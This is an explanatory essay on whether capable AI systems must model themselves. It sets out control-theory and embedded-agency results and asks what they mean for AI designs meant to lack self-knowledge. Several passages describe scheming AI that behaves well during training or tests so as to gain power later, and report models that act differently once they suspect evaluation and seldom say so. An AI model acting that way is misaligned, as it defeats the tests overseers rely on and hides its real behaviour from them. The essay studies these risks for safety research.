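# Does unavoidable self-modelling undermine AI designs meant to lack a self-model?

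## Self-models and the AI designs that try to leave them out

A self-model is any internal state that a system uses to represent or predict itself. The term covers both a robot arm's running estimate of its elbow angle and a chatbot's belief that it is a trained AI with a particular maker. Several proposals for safer AI depend on leaving the self-model out. Their designers want a system that solves engineering problems or answers questions without knowing what it is, because a system ignorant of its own situation cannot plan around it. But arguments from two fields suggest that a competent system has to model itself to some degree. One field is control theory (the mathematics of steering a machine by feedback), and the other is the study of agents that are physically part of the world they act on. If so, whether a design meant to have no self-model can still work depends on how much self-modelling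 competence requires, and on whether a system can have that much without developing the rest.

### One robot, three kinds of self-knowledge

To grip a box on a warehouse shelf, a robot's controller has to track where the arm is, how hard the motors pull, how long the arm takes to respond to a command, and which sent commands have not yet taken effect. This is a low-level self-model, limited to the robot's body and dynamics. It represents the arm only as the object that moves when the controller sends commands, and it contains nothing about AI, warehouses or owners.

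Now suppose the robot also has a language model so that staff can ask it questions, and the model was trained on the company's documents. The documents describe a picking robot called Unit 7, which engineers retrain every Sunday on the week's logs and supervisors test in aisle C with dummy boxes. The robot can recite all of this. It is Unit 7, but no state inside it connects that name with the arm it is moving. It has third-person self-knowledge, which means it knows facts about itself without believing that they are about itself.

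First-person self-knowledge begins when the robot recognizes that it is Unit 7. It can then treat a light, oddly clean box in aisle C as evidence that a supervisor is watching its current movement, and it can infer that its movements today will shape its retraining on Sunday. The robot has learned nothing new about Unit 7, but it can now use what it already knew to choose its next action.

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, call this self-locating knowledge and illustrate it with an example adapted from philosophy. Brad Pitt wakes with total amnesia and reads a newspaper story about the actor Brad Pitt. If the story mentions that Brad Pitt must take a daily medication, he won't look for it until he realizes that he might be that Brad Pitt. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute make the same distinction in *Lessons from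 a Chimp*, between "third-party" and "first-party" understanding.

More facts do not by themselves carry a system across that line. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, put a footnote in his report addressed to any language model that might one day train on it, telling the model which company was training it and on whose servers. He then remarked that it is unclear what any given model should conclude from such a sentence. (He had made the details up.)

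Still, the three kinds are easier to separate in theory than in a useful machine. Carlsmith imagines a robot butler that needs to know where its body is to avoid knocking over the plants, what time it is to schedule appointments, and what it is capable of to judge which tasks to take on. He expects that a butler built in the default way would have roughly a human butler's awareness of its situation. But of these three needs, only avoiding the plants requires a low-level self-model. Scheduling appointments requires a clock. The question of what the butler is capable of is ambiguous, because lifting a sofa depends on its motors, while giving sound tax advice depends on a trained network.

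The forced self-model is the part of a self-model that a system needs to do its task well. Confinement means that a system's self-model stays low-level and does not grow into knowledge that the system is an AI being trained or tested. Confinement looks easy for the warehouse controller but doubtful for the butler.

### Situational awareness in safety arguments

Situational awareness is a system's knowledge that it is an AI, how its makers trained it, and whether they are testing it or using it, held in a form the system can act on. Berglund and colleagues set three conditions for it: the model knows in technical detail how people develop models like it, it can recognise which stage of development it is in, and both pieces of knowledge are self-locating, meaning the model knows they apply to itself. The last condition matters most, because a model that met only the other two could know exactly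 how to do well on a safety test and never apply that knowledge.

The safety argument starts from the fact that developers rely on tests to decide whether a system is fit for release. A system that has goals its developers did not intend, and knows it is being tested, can behave well until the test is over. Berglund and colleagues call this a silent failure, because the system passes and nobody learns that the result is worthless. Carlsmith's "schemer" likewise performs well during training so that it, or other AIs, will have more power later. He lists three prerequisites: situational awareness, goals that reach beyond the current training episode, and a belief that scoring well now will serve those goals. Removing situational awareness blocks the plan whatever the goals are, so it appeals to anyone who doubts that developers can control the goals.

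Google DeepMind's *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* applies this reasoning in tests of whether a model can work out facts about its own deployment and get around oversight. A model that fails these tests very likely cannot scheme successfully, so its failure can be part of a case for releasing it.

Carlsmith warns that scheming may take very little awareness. A model could decide that, whoever it is and whatever the year, it will probably do better by its goals if it scores well now and gains power later. A vague sense that something is grading its movements might be enough for the warehouse robot, even if it never learned that it is Unit 7. A design that hides names, dates and makers but leaves that sense in place has not achieved confinement.

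*The Reasoning Trap* (2026) divides situational awareness into five levels, from recognising oneself as an AI, through telling tests from real use and understanding one's training, to reasoning about how one's outputs will affect one's own future. "Self modeling", in which a system predicts its own behaviour and reasons about its own limits, is at the top, and the danger lies in the two highest levels. The warehouse controller does not fit this scale, because it predicts its own movements many times a second but does not even recognise itself as an AI. So a proof that every good controller must predict itself does not by itself prove that every good controller moves towards scheming, even though both literatures use the word "self-model".

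Judging whether current systems have situational awareness depends partly on knowing what the tests measure. *AwarenessBench* (2026) includes multiple-choice questions in which a model judges from cues in a text whether it belongs to training, evaluation or deployment, and treats success as a kind of self-location. A model with only third-person knowledge could pass, much as Unit 7 could pick out photographs of aisle C. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) raises the similar worry that a model may recognise a public benchmark from memory, or give a fluent account of its own behaviour from a learned template. The review rates situational awareness "weakly implausible", but the studies it considers on this point date from 2024 and 2025.

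Newer models look different. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes running Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in an environment built to tempt it into cheating. Telling the model, in one added line, that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line had little effect on the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a few days and used a single environment, and the line may have acted partly as a hint to behave. But a model that had only memorised facts about benchmarks would have no reason to change its behaviour.

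Anthropic found similar evidence when it inspected model internals. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports the company's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts, its Mythos 5.2 model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no indication of which way the choices shifted, or how far. Testers also can't count on a model to mention what it has noticed. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, when the UK institute tested the older Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in 2.3% of interactions.

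*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study at OpenAI, found that telling an agent it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct. All six models studied also did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use, the opposite of what one would expect from a scheming model that behaves well when tested. If this holds up generally, being tested matters less than what a model guesses the test is for. Such guesses can draw on third-person knowledge of how people test AI, so that knowledge is less safe than it first appears.

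### Designs that restrict what a system knows

A domain-restricted AI is built to be competent in some subjects and ignorant of others. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes a simple version called STEM AI. Engineers train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, then use transparency tools to inspect the network's internal workings and check that it is not modelling anything outside those subjects. The stated purpose is to avoid modelling humans, since a system without a detailed model of human behaviour is much less able to deceive them. The proposal does not name self-knowledge as something to exclude, but the restriction excludes it anyway, because the model's own training run and overseers are not abstract science problems.

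Hubinger thinks that, in the limit, the best solver of STEM problems would probably acquire instrumental goals that put it at odds with people, so the training objective is not safe in itself. Safety would have to come from keeping the model inside the sandbox in practice, and even that is not quite enough, because a model that considers only sandbox matters could still create another model that considers the world outside. He thinks engineers could address this by preventing the network from running any internal optimisation, or by ensuring that any such optimisation is myopic, meaning that it picks outputs by a fixed standard and ignores their consequences. The absence of human models should make either easier, because modelling an agent may make a network more likely to become one.

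He considered usefulness one of the proposal's biggest problems, since a system restricted to STEM could have far fewer applications, and he left open how well machine learning would do on hard STEM problems compared with language or robotics. Solving some of those problems might be valuable enough to make up for the restriction. Advances in protein folding and nanotechnology could bring enormous economic gains and help cure major illnesses, and the builder might gain a lead big enough to cover the work of making other kinds of AI safe. But STEM AI is the only one of his eleven proposals that cannot help with alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people want, because that work consists largely of thinking about people, which a STEM AI avoids in order to be safe. A STEM AI might therefore make it easier to build dangerous AI but not safe AI.

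Hubinger refers readers to *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) for the case against human models. Their leading argument is that human models make an AI's work harder to audit. Imagine that engineers want an AI to design a mass transit system for a new city. They test it on invented city data, then on stranger invented data, and the designs look reasonable and come with supporting metrics. If the system knows about transit and nothing about human judgement, a design that looks good is probably good, because the system could not have aimed at making it look good. If the system models the people who approve designs, it may have optimised for their approval, and they are checking its work with the same judgement it has learned to satisfy. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who has studied past exam papers instead of the subject, so that the score becomes a worse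 measure of the student's knowledge as it rises.

They admit that leaving out human models does not make the audit fully independent. Engineers who reject odd-looking designs and debug the system until its designs look right are also selecting for whatever passes the audit. This pressure is weaker because it acts only when people intervene, not throughout the system's own search.

They also worry about bugs. If engineers make a mistake in the objective, a system pursuing something abstract, like puzzles, will probably do less harm than one that has detailed information about what people want and dread. In a small example from OpenAI, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward while the company was fine-tuning GPT-2. Human raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to write only sexually explicit text.

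The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah accepted much of this reasoning but rejected the conclusion. He argued that an AI system could pursue a vast number of goals, and that each bit of information about what people want halves the number that remain. The most useful systems will be those that obtain the most bits and interpret them correctly, and such systems will understand people well, whether or not anyone intended it. Avoiding human models therefore greatly reduces performance. He thought developers would accept that loss only under unusual conditions, such as strong global coordination or a single developer far ahead of the rest. Kumar and Garrabrant had conceded part of this point, noting that it is hard even to state the transit problem without some model of the people who ride trains, and that abstract puzzles carry traces of whoever set them.

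In a later conversation with Shah, Garrabrant based his case instead on how easily overseers could check what a system is thinking about. He thought they might learn to distinguish a system thinking about physics from one thinking about people, but had little hope that they could distinguish a system that models people to help them from one that models people to manipulate them. Shah agreed that the second distinction is harder, though he was more optimistic about oversight in general. Shah also worried that while ignorance might keep a STEM AI safe if it were somewhat smarter than people, a vastly smarter one with goals of its own would have reason to learn about humans and could do so quickly.

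Garrabrant's point about checking also applies to self-models. Inspection may be able to settle whether a system represents itself as an AI at all, but not whether it uses its self-knowledge harmlessly. That is a reason to want confinement even if a well-behaved system with full self-knowledge is possible. But confinement helps only if the unavoidable self-model stops short of representing the system as an AI.

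### What each design has to keep out

STEM AI can tolerate a low-level self-model. A version that ran laboratory equipment would need one, and it would learn nothing about its overseers from joint angles. The design has to exclude first-person self-knowledge, and it is most vulnerable to third-person self-knowledge, because machine learning is a branch of engineering. A sandbox that includes computer science includes a general description of the system inside it, unless filtering the training data can remove the parts of the subject that describe such systems and leave the rest.

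A system without human models, by contrast, could know in the first person that it is a program with limited memory without compromising an audit. But it must not know about the people who train, test and approve it, even in the third person. On this view, the system can safely know that an output is its own, but not that people will act on it.

A self-unaware oracle is a question-answering system with no concept of "me". It can know everything about computers, including the one it runs on, as long as it never identifies that computer as itself. Scientist AI, a proposed predictor without goals, does not need to exclude any of the three kinds of self-model, because its safety is supposed to come from having no preferences about the effects of its answers.

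Four positions follow from these differences. The first is that any capable system has to model itself, so designs that rely on the lack of a self-model will either perform badly or develop one anyway. The second is that some self-model is unavoidable but can be limited to the system's body and dynamics, such as joint angles, delays and past commands. Defenders of the self-unaware oracle argue that a predictor with no body to control does not need a self-model. The case for Scientist AI is that a predictor may have a model of what it is, provided that it has no preferences about what its predictions bring about.

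## The case that competence forces a system to model itself

The argument that every capable system has to model itself has four steps. To control something well, a system needs a model of it. A system acts through its own body and outputs, so these are part of what it has to control. It therefore needs a model of itself. Finally, there is no clear point at which that model should stop. For example, the delay in the warehouse robot's arm depends partly on how busy its computer is, which depends on what else the engineers are running on it, which depends on whether they are testing new software that week. A controller that keeps getting better at predicting the delay has some reason to model these causes too, and eventually the people who train and test the robot.

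Mathematicians and control theorists have proved several results that seem to supply the early steps of this argument. The results differ in their assumptions, and even more in what the system is supposed to model. The word "model" is also ambiguous. Even within current machine learning, people use "world model" for anything from a learned simulator to a video generator, according to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026).

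### Two remembered numbers

A toy problem, small enough to work by hand, shows how control can require a self-model. A cart sits on a rail at position x, and a controller has to bring it to 0. Each command u moves the cart by u units, but only after a delay, so that

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t−2).

Control theorists call the cart the plant, meaning the thing the controller steers. It starts at 6, with no earlier commands on their way.

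The obvious rule is to command the opposite of whatever position the controller reads, u(t) = −x(t), but this makes the cart swing more and more widely. At step 0 the controller sends −6, which is correct. The cart has not moved by step 1 or step 2, so the controller sends −6 twice more. The first command brings the cart to 0 at step 3, and the other two move it on to −12 by step 5. The controller then overcorrects the other way, and the cart reaches 24 at step 10 and −42 at step 14.

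A better rule includes the pending commands: u(t) = −(x(t) + u(t−1) + u(t−2)). The sum in the brackets is where the cart will be at step t+2, once those commands have taken effect, and the new command cancels it. At steps 1 and 2 the controller still reads a position of 6, but it has recorded the −6 it sent, so it sends nothing more.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
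| Position, ignoring past commands | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | −6 | −12 | −12 | −6 | 6 |
| Position, remembering two commands | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The self-model that the controller must have here is a memory of two numbers, its last two commands. The cart's current position cannot replace them, because neither command has affected the cart's movement yet. The controller could work them out from older position readings, but only by applying its own rule to those readings, and a record of that rule is also a self-model.

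How much self-modelling is forced depends on how well the controller has to perform. A rule with no memory that makes only small corrections, u(t) = −0.2x(t), still keeps the cart within a quarter of a unit of 0 from step 8 onwards. Remembering the commands makes control faster and more exact, but if the task requires neither, nothing forces the self-model. Even the fast controller can use the two remembered numbers simply as quantities that are about to change x, without representing them as its own commands.

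### What a good regulator has to model

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, tried to prove the general claim for anything that holds a system steady. In their set-up, events in the regulator and events in the rest of the system jointly determine an outcome. In one example, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. The regulator is what happens in the hunter's brain, the rest of the system is the flight of the bird and the working of the gun, and the outcome is a hit or a miss. They measure success by entropy, or how spread out the outcomes are. The best regulator is the one whose outcomes have the lowest entropy when the probabilities of events in the rest of the system are held fixed.

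To prove this, suppose that the regulator's responses to a given event sometimes lead to one outcome and sometimes to another. Shifting some probability towards whichever outcome is already more common would make the outcomes less spread out, so the regulator was not optimal. All of an optimal regulator's responses to a given event must therefore lead to the same outcome, so it can always use just one of them without doing worse. The simplest optimal regulator then has one fixed response to each event in the system. Conant and Ashby call this mapping from events to responses a model.

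Conant and Ashby noted that other regulators could do just as well without being models, and called these "unnecessarily complex". Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, conclude that the good regulator theorem does not prove the claim in its title, since it covers only some good regulators. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object to what counts as a model, because a mapping that assigns the same response to every event qualifies. For example, a shutter nailed shut keeps a darkroom dark whatever the weather. Since the outcome never varies, the shutter is an optimal regulator of the simplest kind, and so by the theorem it is a model of the weather. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the result to cases where chance also affects the outcome, which brings it closer to real machines.

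A more basic limit is that the theorem doesn't show that a regulator must model itself, because it defines the "system" as everything except the regulator. Even on a generous reading, the hunter has a model only of the bird and the gun. The hunter's posture counts as one of the disturbances, alongside the wind and the light, so facts about the body are treated as facts about the world that the regulator has to cope with.

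Virgo and colleagues rescue the slogan by changing what it means to have a model. They treat an agent and its environment as two coupled deterministic machines that move in discrete steps, and let an observer choose which joint states count as good. The agent is a good regulator if the pair, once inside some set of good joint states, never leaves it. The theorem assumes only that such a set exists.

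From such a collection the observer can read off "beliefs". Take a thermostat meant to hold a room between 19 and 25 °C. While the heating is on, the room warms by one degree per step until it reaches 24, and the heating switches off. The room then cools by one degree per step until it reaches 20, and the heating switches on again. Once this cycle is running, the thermostat is "on" only when the room is between 20 and 23 degrees, and "off" only when it is between 21 and 24. An observer can treat each range as what the thermostat believes in that state, and the beliefs will change with its readings as they should. Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can do this for every good regulator.

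The drawback is that the model depends on the observer as much as on the agent, and it can be trivial. Their example is a doorstop, which has only one state, so whatever belief the observer assigns to it never changes. At the other extreme, a detective's state of mind changes with each clue, so the attributed beliefs would track what the detective really knows about the case.

The good states may also concern the agent itself, as when an animal holds its body temperature steady. The model is still of the environment, even though this is where one might most expect a theorem to produce a self-model. The animal's internal state carries a belief about the world outside. Virgo and colleagues do let the environment include the agent's position, so the model can again include facts about where the body is, as part of the environment.

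### The internal model principle

Control theorists have a more exact result, the internal model principle. Sontag, in *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*, calls it a "mold" for many theorems, each with its own technical conditions. Francis and Wonham proved the best-known version in 1976. It applies to linear systems, in which effects add up and are proportional to their causes, and it assumes that the system is already divided into a controller and the plant it controls. The controller must drive the error to zero for a whole class of outside disturbances, even if the plant's properties change, but it need not do so if its own properties change. Under these conditions, the controller has to contain a part that can generate the same signals as the disturbances.

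Cruise control on a long, even uphill slope is a simple case. A controller that opens the throttle in proportion to the current speed error will settle slightly below the target speed, because it opens the throttle only when there is an error. Engineers fix this by adding a running total of past errors. The total stops changing when the error reaches zero, and by then it is just large enough to hold the extra throttle needed for the hill. This total is the internal model of the slope, in the sense that the slope is constant and so is the total when there are no new errors.

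A model of this kind can be very simple. Sontag works through a description of how the bacterium *E. coli* adapts to a constant level of a chemical in its surroundings, and finds the internal model in a single quantity, the combined concentration of bound and unbound receptors. Sontag also explains that the theorem needs an extra condition such as robustness, because a device that always outputs zero gives the required output without containing a model of anything.

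The classical principle gives no self-model, because the controller models only the external signal. But Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, found that in one version of the principle the controller models the full system, including itself. They assume that the environment runs on its own, unaffected by the plant or the controller. They also assume that the controller eventually brings the full system into target states from any starting point and keeps it there, and that once there, it can carry on without readings from the plant. To recover the classical conclusion, that the controller models only the environment, they must add the assumption that each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the full system, which they find hard to justify.

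Of these results, this one comes closest to proving that a controller must model itself, but it has very little to do with self-knowledge. A model here is a simplified copy, defined by a rule that assigns each state of the full system to a state of the controller so that the two stay in step over time. The rule in the proof drops the environment and the plant and keeps the controller's own state, so the controller models itself only in the sense that anything is a copy of itself. Baltieri and colleagues also point out that the assumption about running without readings fails when noise keeps disturbing the plant and the controller has to react. A warehouse arm works under those conditions all day.

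These results also get weaker outside linear systems. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) notes that nonlinear versions of the principle need further structural assumptions, and offers a theorem that avoids them by treating the world and the regulator as computer programs. The theorem uses how much shorter the shortest possible description of the world's output is with the regulator running than with it switched off. If it is 20 bits shorter, a regulator that shares no information with the world has a probability of about one in a million, up to a constant factor. This holds very generally, but "model" now means only that knowing the regulator makes the world easier to describe. The regulator does not need to contain a working copy of anything, and the information it shares is with the world outside it.

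### General agents

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove a stronger result about agents that can pursue many different goals. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent chooses between at least two actions in each, and a transition function gives the probability of every possible next state. They assume that these probabilities never change, every state is reachable from every other, the agent sees the full state, and it does not act at random. A goal is a sequence of things to bring about, or a choice between such sequences, and its depth is the number of items in the sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

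The theorem is that an observer can recover the transition function from such an agent's choices. Suppose the warehouse robot's gripper keeps hold of a smooth box 70% of the time. An experimenter offers the robot a choice between two goals for 100 attempts, which are to succeed on at most k of them or to succeed on more than k. The robot must commit to one goal with its first action. When k is 50, a competent robot chooses more than k, and when k is 90, it chooses at most k. The experimenter raises k until the robot switches, somewhere near 70, and so learns the gripper's success rate without looking inside the robot. Repeating this for every action in every state yields the whole function.

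If P is the true probability, the error of the estimate is at most √(2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ))). For the gripper, which fails 10% of the time, this limit is about 0.07 at a depth of 101 and about 0.007 at a depth of 10,001. An agent that can carry out longer plans must therefore contain a more accurate model. The result also seems to hold when its assumptions are partly violated. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, but the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error.

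This is much better evidence for the first step of the argument than the older theorems, because the model represents real dynamics and can predict them. The theorem also applies to the robot's body, since it implies that the robot must encode its gripper's success rate. But it classifies that rate as a fact about the environment, because it assigns only the choice of action to the agent. Richens and colleagues add that they have shown only that the agent's behaviour encodes a model. They make no claim about whether the agent plans with it, or about what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

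The theorem does not extend to agents whose goals all concern the very next step, which can be optimal without containing such a model. An agent of this kind only has to pick the better action, and it can do that without knowing how likely either action is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could extract even a rough estimate of the transition probabilities from its choices. The need for a model therefore comes from goals that take several steps, which matters for whether the theorem covers a pure predictor.

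Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions. Agents that act partly at random must still contain the transition probabilities, provided their failure rate is below one half, and so must agents that cannot fully observe their state. Cifuentes explains that this applies even to an agent that sees nothing because the goals in the proof refer to the hidden states. After its first move, such an agent can do no better than wander, and it needs the probabilities only to decide which goal to bet on. If the goals refer to what the agent observes instead, an optimal agent need not know the underlying world.

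That qualification matters for situational awareness. The robot cannot directly observe whether it is in a test or in ordinary use. If its goals concern only boxes it can see, and boxes behave the same way in both situations, the theorem does not imply that it must represent the difference.

### No exact edge between a system and its world

All of these theorems start with a boundary that someone has drawn between the system and its world. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue that this boundary is never exact for a real machine. They contrast Alexei, who is playing a video game, with Emmy, who is inside the world she is trying to change. Alexei affects the game only through the controller and sees it only through the screen, so he can hold the whole game in his head and never has to think about himself. Emmy's decisions are events in her world, and she is made of the same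 sort of parts as everything else in it.

The warehouse robot is in Emmy's position. If its computer and motors share a battery, a longer search for the best path leaves less charge for following it. The search changes what the robot can do next, even though it sends no command to the arm and would not appear as an action in a diagram of inputs and outputs. A robot that plans well has to allow for the charge its own planning uses. Demski and Garrabrant conclude more generally that an agent must include itself in its model of the world, because the world "cannot be fully separated from oneself".

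The self-model this requires cannot be complete. A full model of the world would include a full model of the agent, which would have to be as big as the agent and so could not fit inside it. Even a smaller model can become wrong because of its own effects, since it is part of the world it describes. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a map of a road still under construction, which can never be accurate because the builders read each version and deliberately build something different.

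Very detailed self-knowledge can also make an agent choose badly, at least if it reasons by strict proof, so more self-knowledge does not always mean more competence. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and cares only about money. It knows its own program and searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 pays more, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Given enough time to search, it takes the $5. If there were a proof that the $5 pays more, the agent would take the $5, and the statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing" would then be true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false first half is always true. Löb's theorem says that if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. So the proof exists, and the agent finds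 it.

*Embedded Agency* is an informal survey of obstacles to a theory of agents like Emmy, and it doesn't prove that a machine must model itself to do well. A computer playing a video game is as much a physical object as the warehouse robot, but very little of its physical state leaks into the game, so it can play superbly without any model of its own hardware. The amount of self-modelling that the missing boundary forces depends on how much the leaks hurt performance. The robot with the shared battery might need to model only one more number, such as the charge that a second of planning uses up.

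The embedded-agency argument gives the fourth step some support, though. A system much smaller than its world has to rely on what Demski and Garrabrant call high-level models, which describe the world in terms of tables and chairs instead of atoms. The same pressure applies to its self-model. Limited memory restricts how much detail a self-model can hold, but not what the model can be about. "This is a trained AI, and its makers are testing it" takes less memory than a minute of recorded joint angles, and for some tasks it predicts more. So the fact that no agent can model itself completely doesn't help a designer who wants confinement.

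### How far up the forced part goes

None of the theorems represents the fact that a system is an AI. They can include facts about the body, such as the gripper's success rate or the hunter's posture, because they treat the body as part of the world. They do not include facts about training under either the world or the agent, because they take the controller or agent as given and do not represent where it came from.

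The best argument that competence forces a system to model more than its body relies on the theorem of Richens and colleagues, and it depends more on how general the agent is than on how skilled it is. Suppose the warehouse has supervisors and the robot is competent at every goal one could set there. Some of those goals will depend on what the supervisors do, such as getting a box to the loading dock before anyone stops the arm. The robot then has to represent the probability that a supervisor steps in after a given movement. That is knowledge about people and also about the effects of the robot's own outputs, since the transition function describes what follows when this particular agent acts.

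This comes close to first-person self-knowledge. The robot could have it without any internal state that connects the arm with Unit 7, or with AI. But Carlsmith warns that scheming might require very little awareness, and his warning applies here because a model of when supervisors step in is already a rough model of oversight. If the theorem's assumptions held, a capable general agent among people would have to contain such a model. A robot whose goals concern only boxes would not need one, and neither would a system like Hubinger's STEM AI if all its goals were about abstract problems. The theorem is therefore a much bigger problem for attempts to build a general agent without self-knowledge than for domain-restricted AI.

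Even for the general agent, the theorem does not cover training. It assumes a fixed agent in an environment whose probabilities never change. Retraining replaces the agent with a slightly different one, and the transition function does not describe that change. A system's belief that its current behaviour will affect how training changes it is central to the worry about scheming, and no result here shows that competence requires this belief.

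The remaining claim is that nothing marks where the self-model should stop. This seems true of the physical world, where the chain from the arm's delay to the engineers' test schedule has no natural break, but a task can supply a stopping point. The robot can time its last few commands and use the average, without representing why the delay is longer this week. Tracing the cause back to the engineers would improve its predictions a little in some weeks. Similarly, the error bound for general agents does not require an agent with limited foresight, or one that sometimes fails, to learn about rare transitions.

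So a system needs a larger self-model as people demand more of it, but for most tasks involving a body the required self-model can probably stay small. A trained network may well end up with a larger one, since training rarely penalises it for learning more than the task requires.

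## The case that forced self-models can stay at the level of body and dynamics

The warehouse robot has to model how hard its gripper squeezes, but it is much less clear why it would have to model the fact that engineers retrain it on Sundays. The hope of keeping the unavoidable self-model small depends on that difference. This hope is justified under a precise condition, and several robots already work with self-models that contain only geometry and motion.

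### When the best policy can ignore training

Divide the facts about a system into body facts B, such as joint angles, motor strength and pending commands, and training facts T, such as who trained it, when they will retrain it and whether they are testing it now. Let W stand for everything else that matters to the task, which for the robot means boxes and shelves. A policy is a rule for choosing actions from what the system observes. The condition for confinement has three parts:

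- What happens next to W and B depends on W, B and the action a, but not on T: P(w′, b′ | w, b, t, a) = P(w′, b′ | w, b, a).
- The reward also depends on W, B and the action, but not on T: R(w, b, t, a) = R(w, b, a).
- If parts of W or B are hidden, T never gives any evidence about them beyond what the system already observes.

If all three hold, some best policy ignores T. We can show this by working backwards from the last step of the task. At that step, the best action is the one with the highest expected reward, and knowing T would not change any action's expected reward. At the step before, the system also has to consider later rewards, but T affects neither the chance of reaching a given state nor the reward expected from there on. The same reasoning applies to every earlier step.

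How much a robot gains from knowing whether it is in a test (T) depends on its other evidence. Suppose one box in ten is a light dummy that looks like a full box, and that supervisors use dummies in every test and nowhere else. A firm grip lifts a full box but crushes a dummy, while a gentle grip lifts a dummy but drops a full box. A robot that cannot tell them apart should always grip firmly, and it succeeds 90% of the time. A robot that knows when it is in a test succeeds every time, so knowing T is worth ten percentage points, even though tests play no part in the physics of boxes and grippers. If engineers put a scale under the shelf, a robot can tell the boxes apart by weight and succeed every time without knowing about tests. Knowing T then adds nothing, so a sensor is sometimes enough to restore the condition.

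*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) proves a general result of this kind for single decisions. It represents a decision problem as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An observation can improve the decision only if some path still links it to the reward once the decision and the system's other observations are fixed. In the paper's example, an imaginary university predicts applicants' grades. Knowing an applicant's high school improves the prediction, but knowing their gender does not, so an optimal predictor can ignore gender. Race influences which school people attend, so the best predictions can vary with race even though the predictor never observes it. Similarly, a robot with a scale will grip more gently in tests without representing tests. So a difference in behaviour between testing and use does not by itself show situational awareness.

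In *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Dietterich works out when an algorithm learning a task with many steps can safely ignore some facts. He notes that people walking from the bedroom to the kitchen do not need to think about where their car is. In the paper's test problem, a taxi has to collect a passenger and drive to a destination. While the taxi is heading for a particular spot, only its position and that spot matter, not whether it has a passenger. Leaving out irrelevant facts reduced the number of values the algorithm had to learn from 14,000 to 632, so leaving them out can make learning easier as well as safer.

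Dietterich's condition allows the system's actions to change the facts it ignores, as long as those changes never affect the relevant ones. The warehouse robot's logs can therefore shape its retraining on Sunday without giving it a reason to think about retraining, but only if the rewards it is trying to earn stop before Sunday. If its objective includes next week's boxes, retraining matters because it changes how the robot will handle them. This is close to Carlsmith's point that scheming requires goals that extend past the current training episode.

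Engineers can check the condition by listing everything that influences the reward, then everything that influences those things, and so on. *Dynamic probabilistic logic models for effective abstractions in RL* (2021) describes this procedure. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (2020) explains why direct causes are not enough: a system that plans ahead also needs the facts that affect the reward later, through something else. For a robot that earns a point for each box on the belt, the search might lead from the box to the grip, then the motor, then the battery, and these last three are all body facts. If the search reaches a person's decision about the robot, it continues into what that person knows and wants.

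### What the condition leaves open

Some optimal policy ignores T, but training may not find it. Another policy could make the same choices while keeping a detailed record of T in its internal state. Everitt and colleagues' definitions have the same limit. Under them, a fact creates a "response incentive" only if every optimal policy responds to it, so if there is no such incentive, we know only that at least one optimal policy doesn't respond.

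Trained networks are rarely optimal. A network that reads the scale badly might do better by using the sign for aisle C as a shortcut, and it would then have learned something about tests that an optimal policy doesn't need. What a network learns beyond what its task requires depends a lot on the data it gets. One that receives only joint angles and pictures of boxes has little from which to learn about Sunday's retraining, unlike one that has read the company's documents.

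The condition can also fail outright. If a supervisor scores each pick, the reward depends on what the supervisor notices and likes. If an overseer can stop the arm, what happens next depends on the overseer's reasons for stopping it. Engineers could replace the supervisor's score with a light beam that counts boxes, but many tasks have no such measure.

Hardware limits are a less obvious difficulty. Suppose the boxes are moving along a belt and the robot's computer slows down as it gets hot. To catch a box, the robot must allow for how long its own planning takes. This delay is a fact about a computation, so it lies between an ordinary body fact and the belief that one is a computer program. A clock can measure it as a single number. But if the engineers run training jobs on the same computer, their schedule helps predict the next minute's delay, and T becomes useful. Giving the robot its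 own computer would fix this. Engineers can therefore usually solve the confinement problem caused by shared hardware with money, unlike the one caused by a reward that depends on human judgement.

### Robots that learn their own bodies

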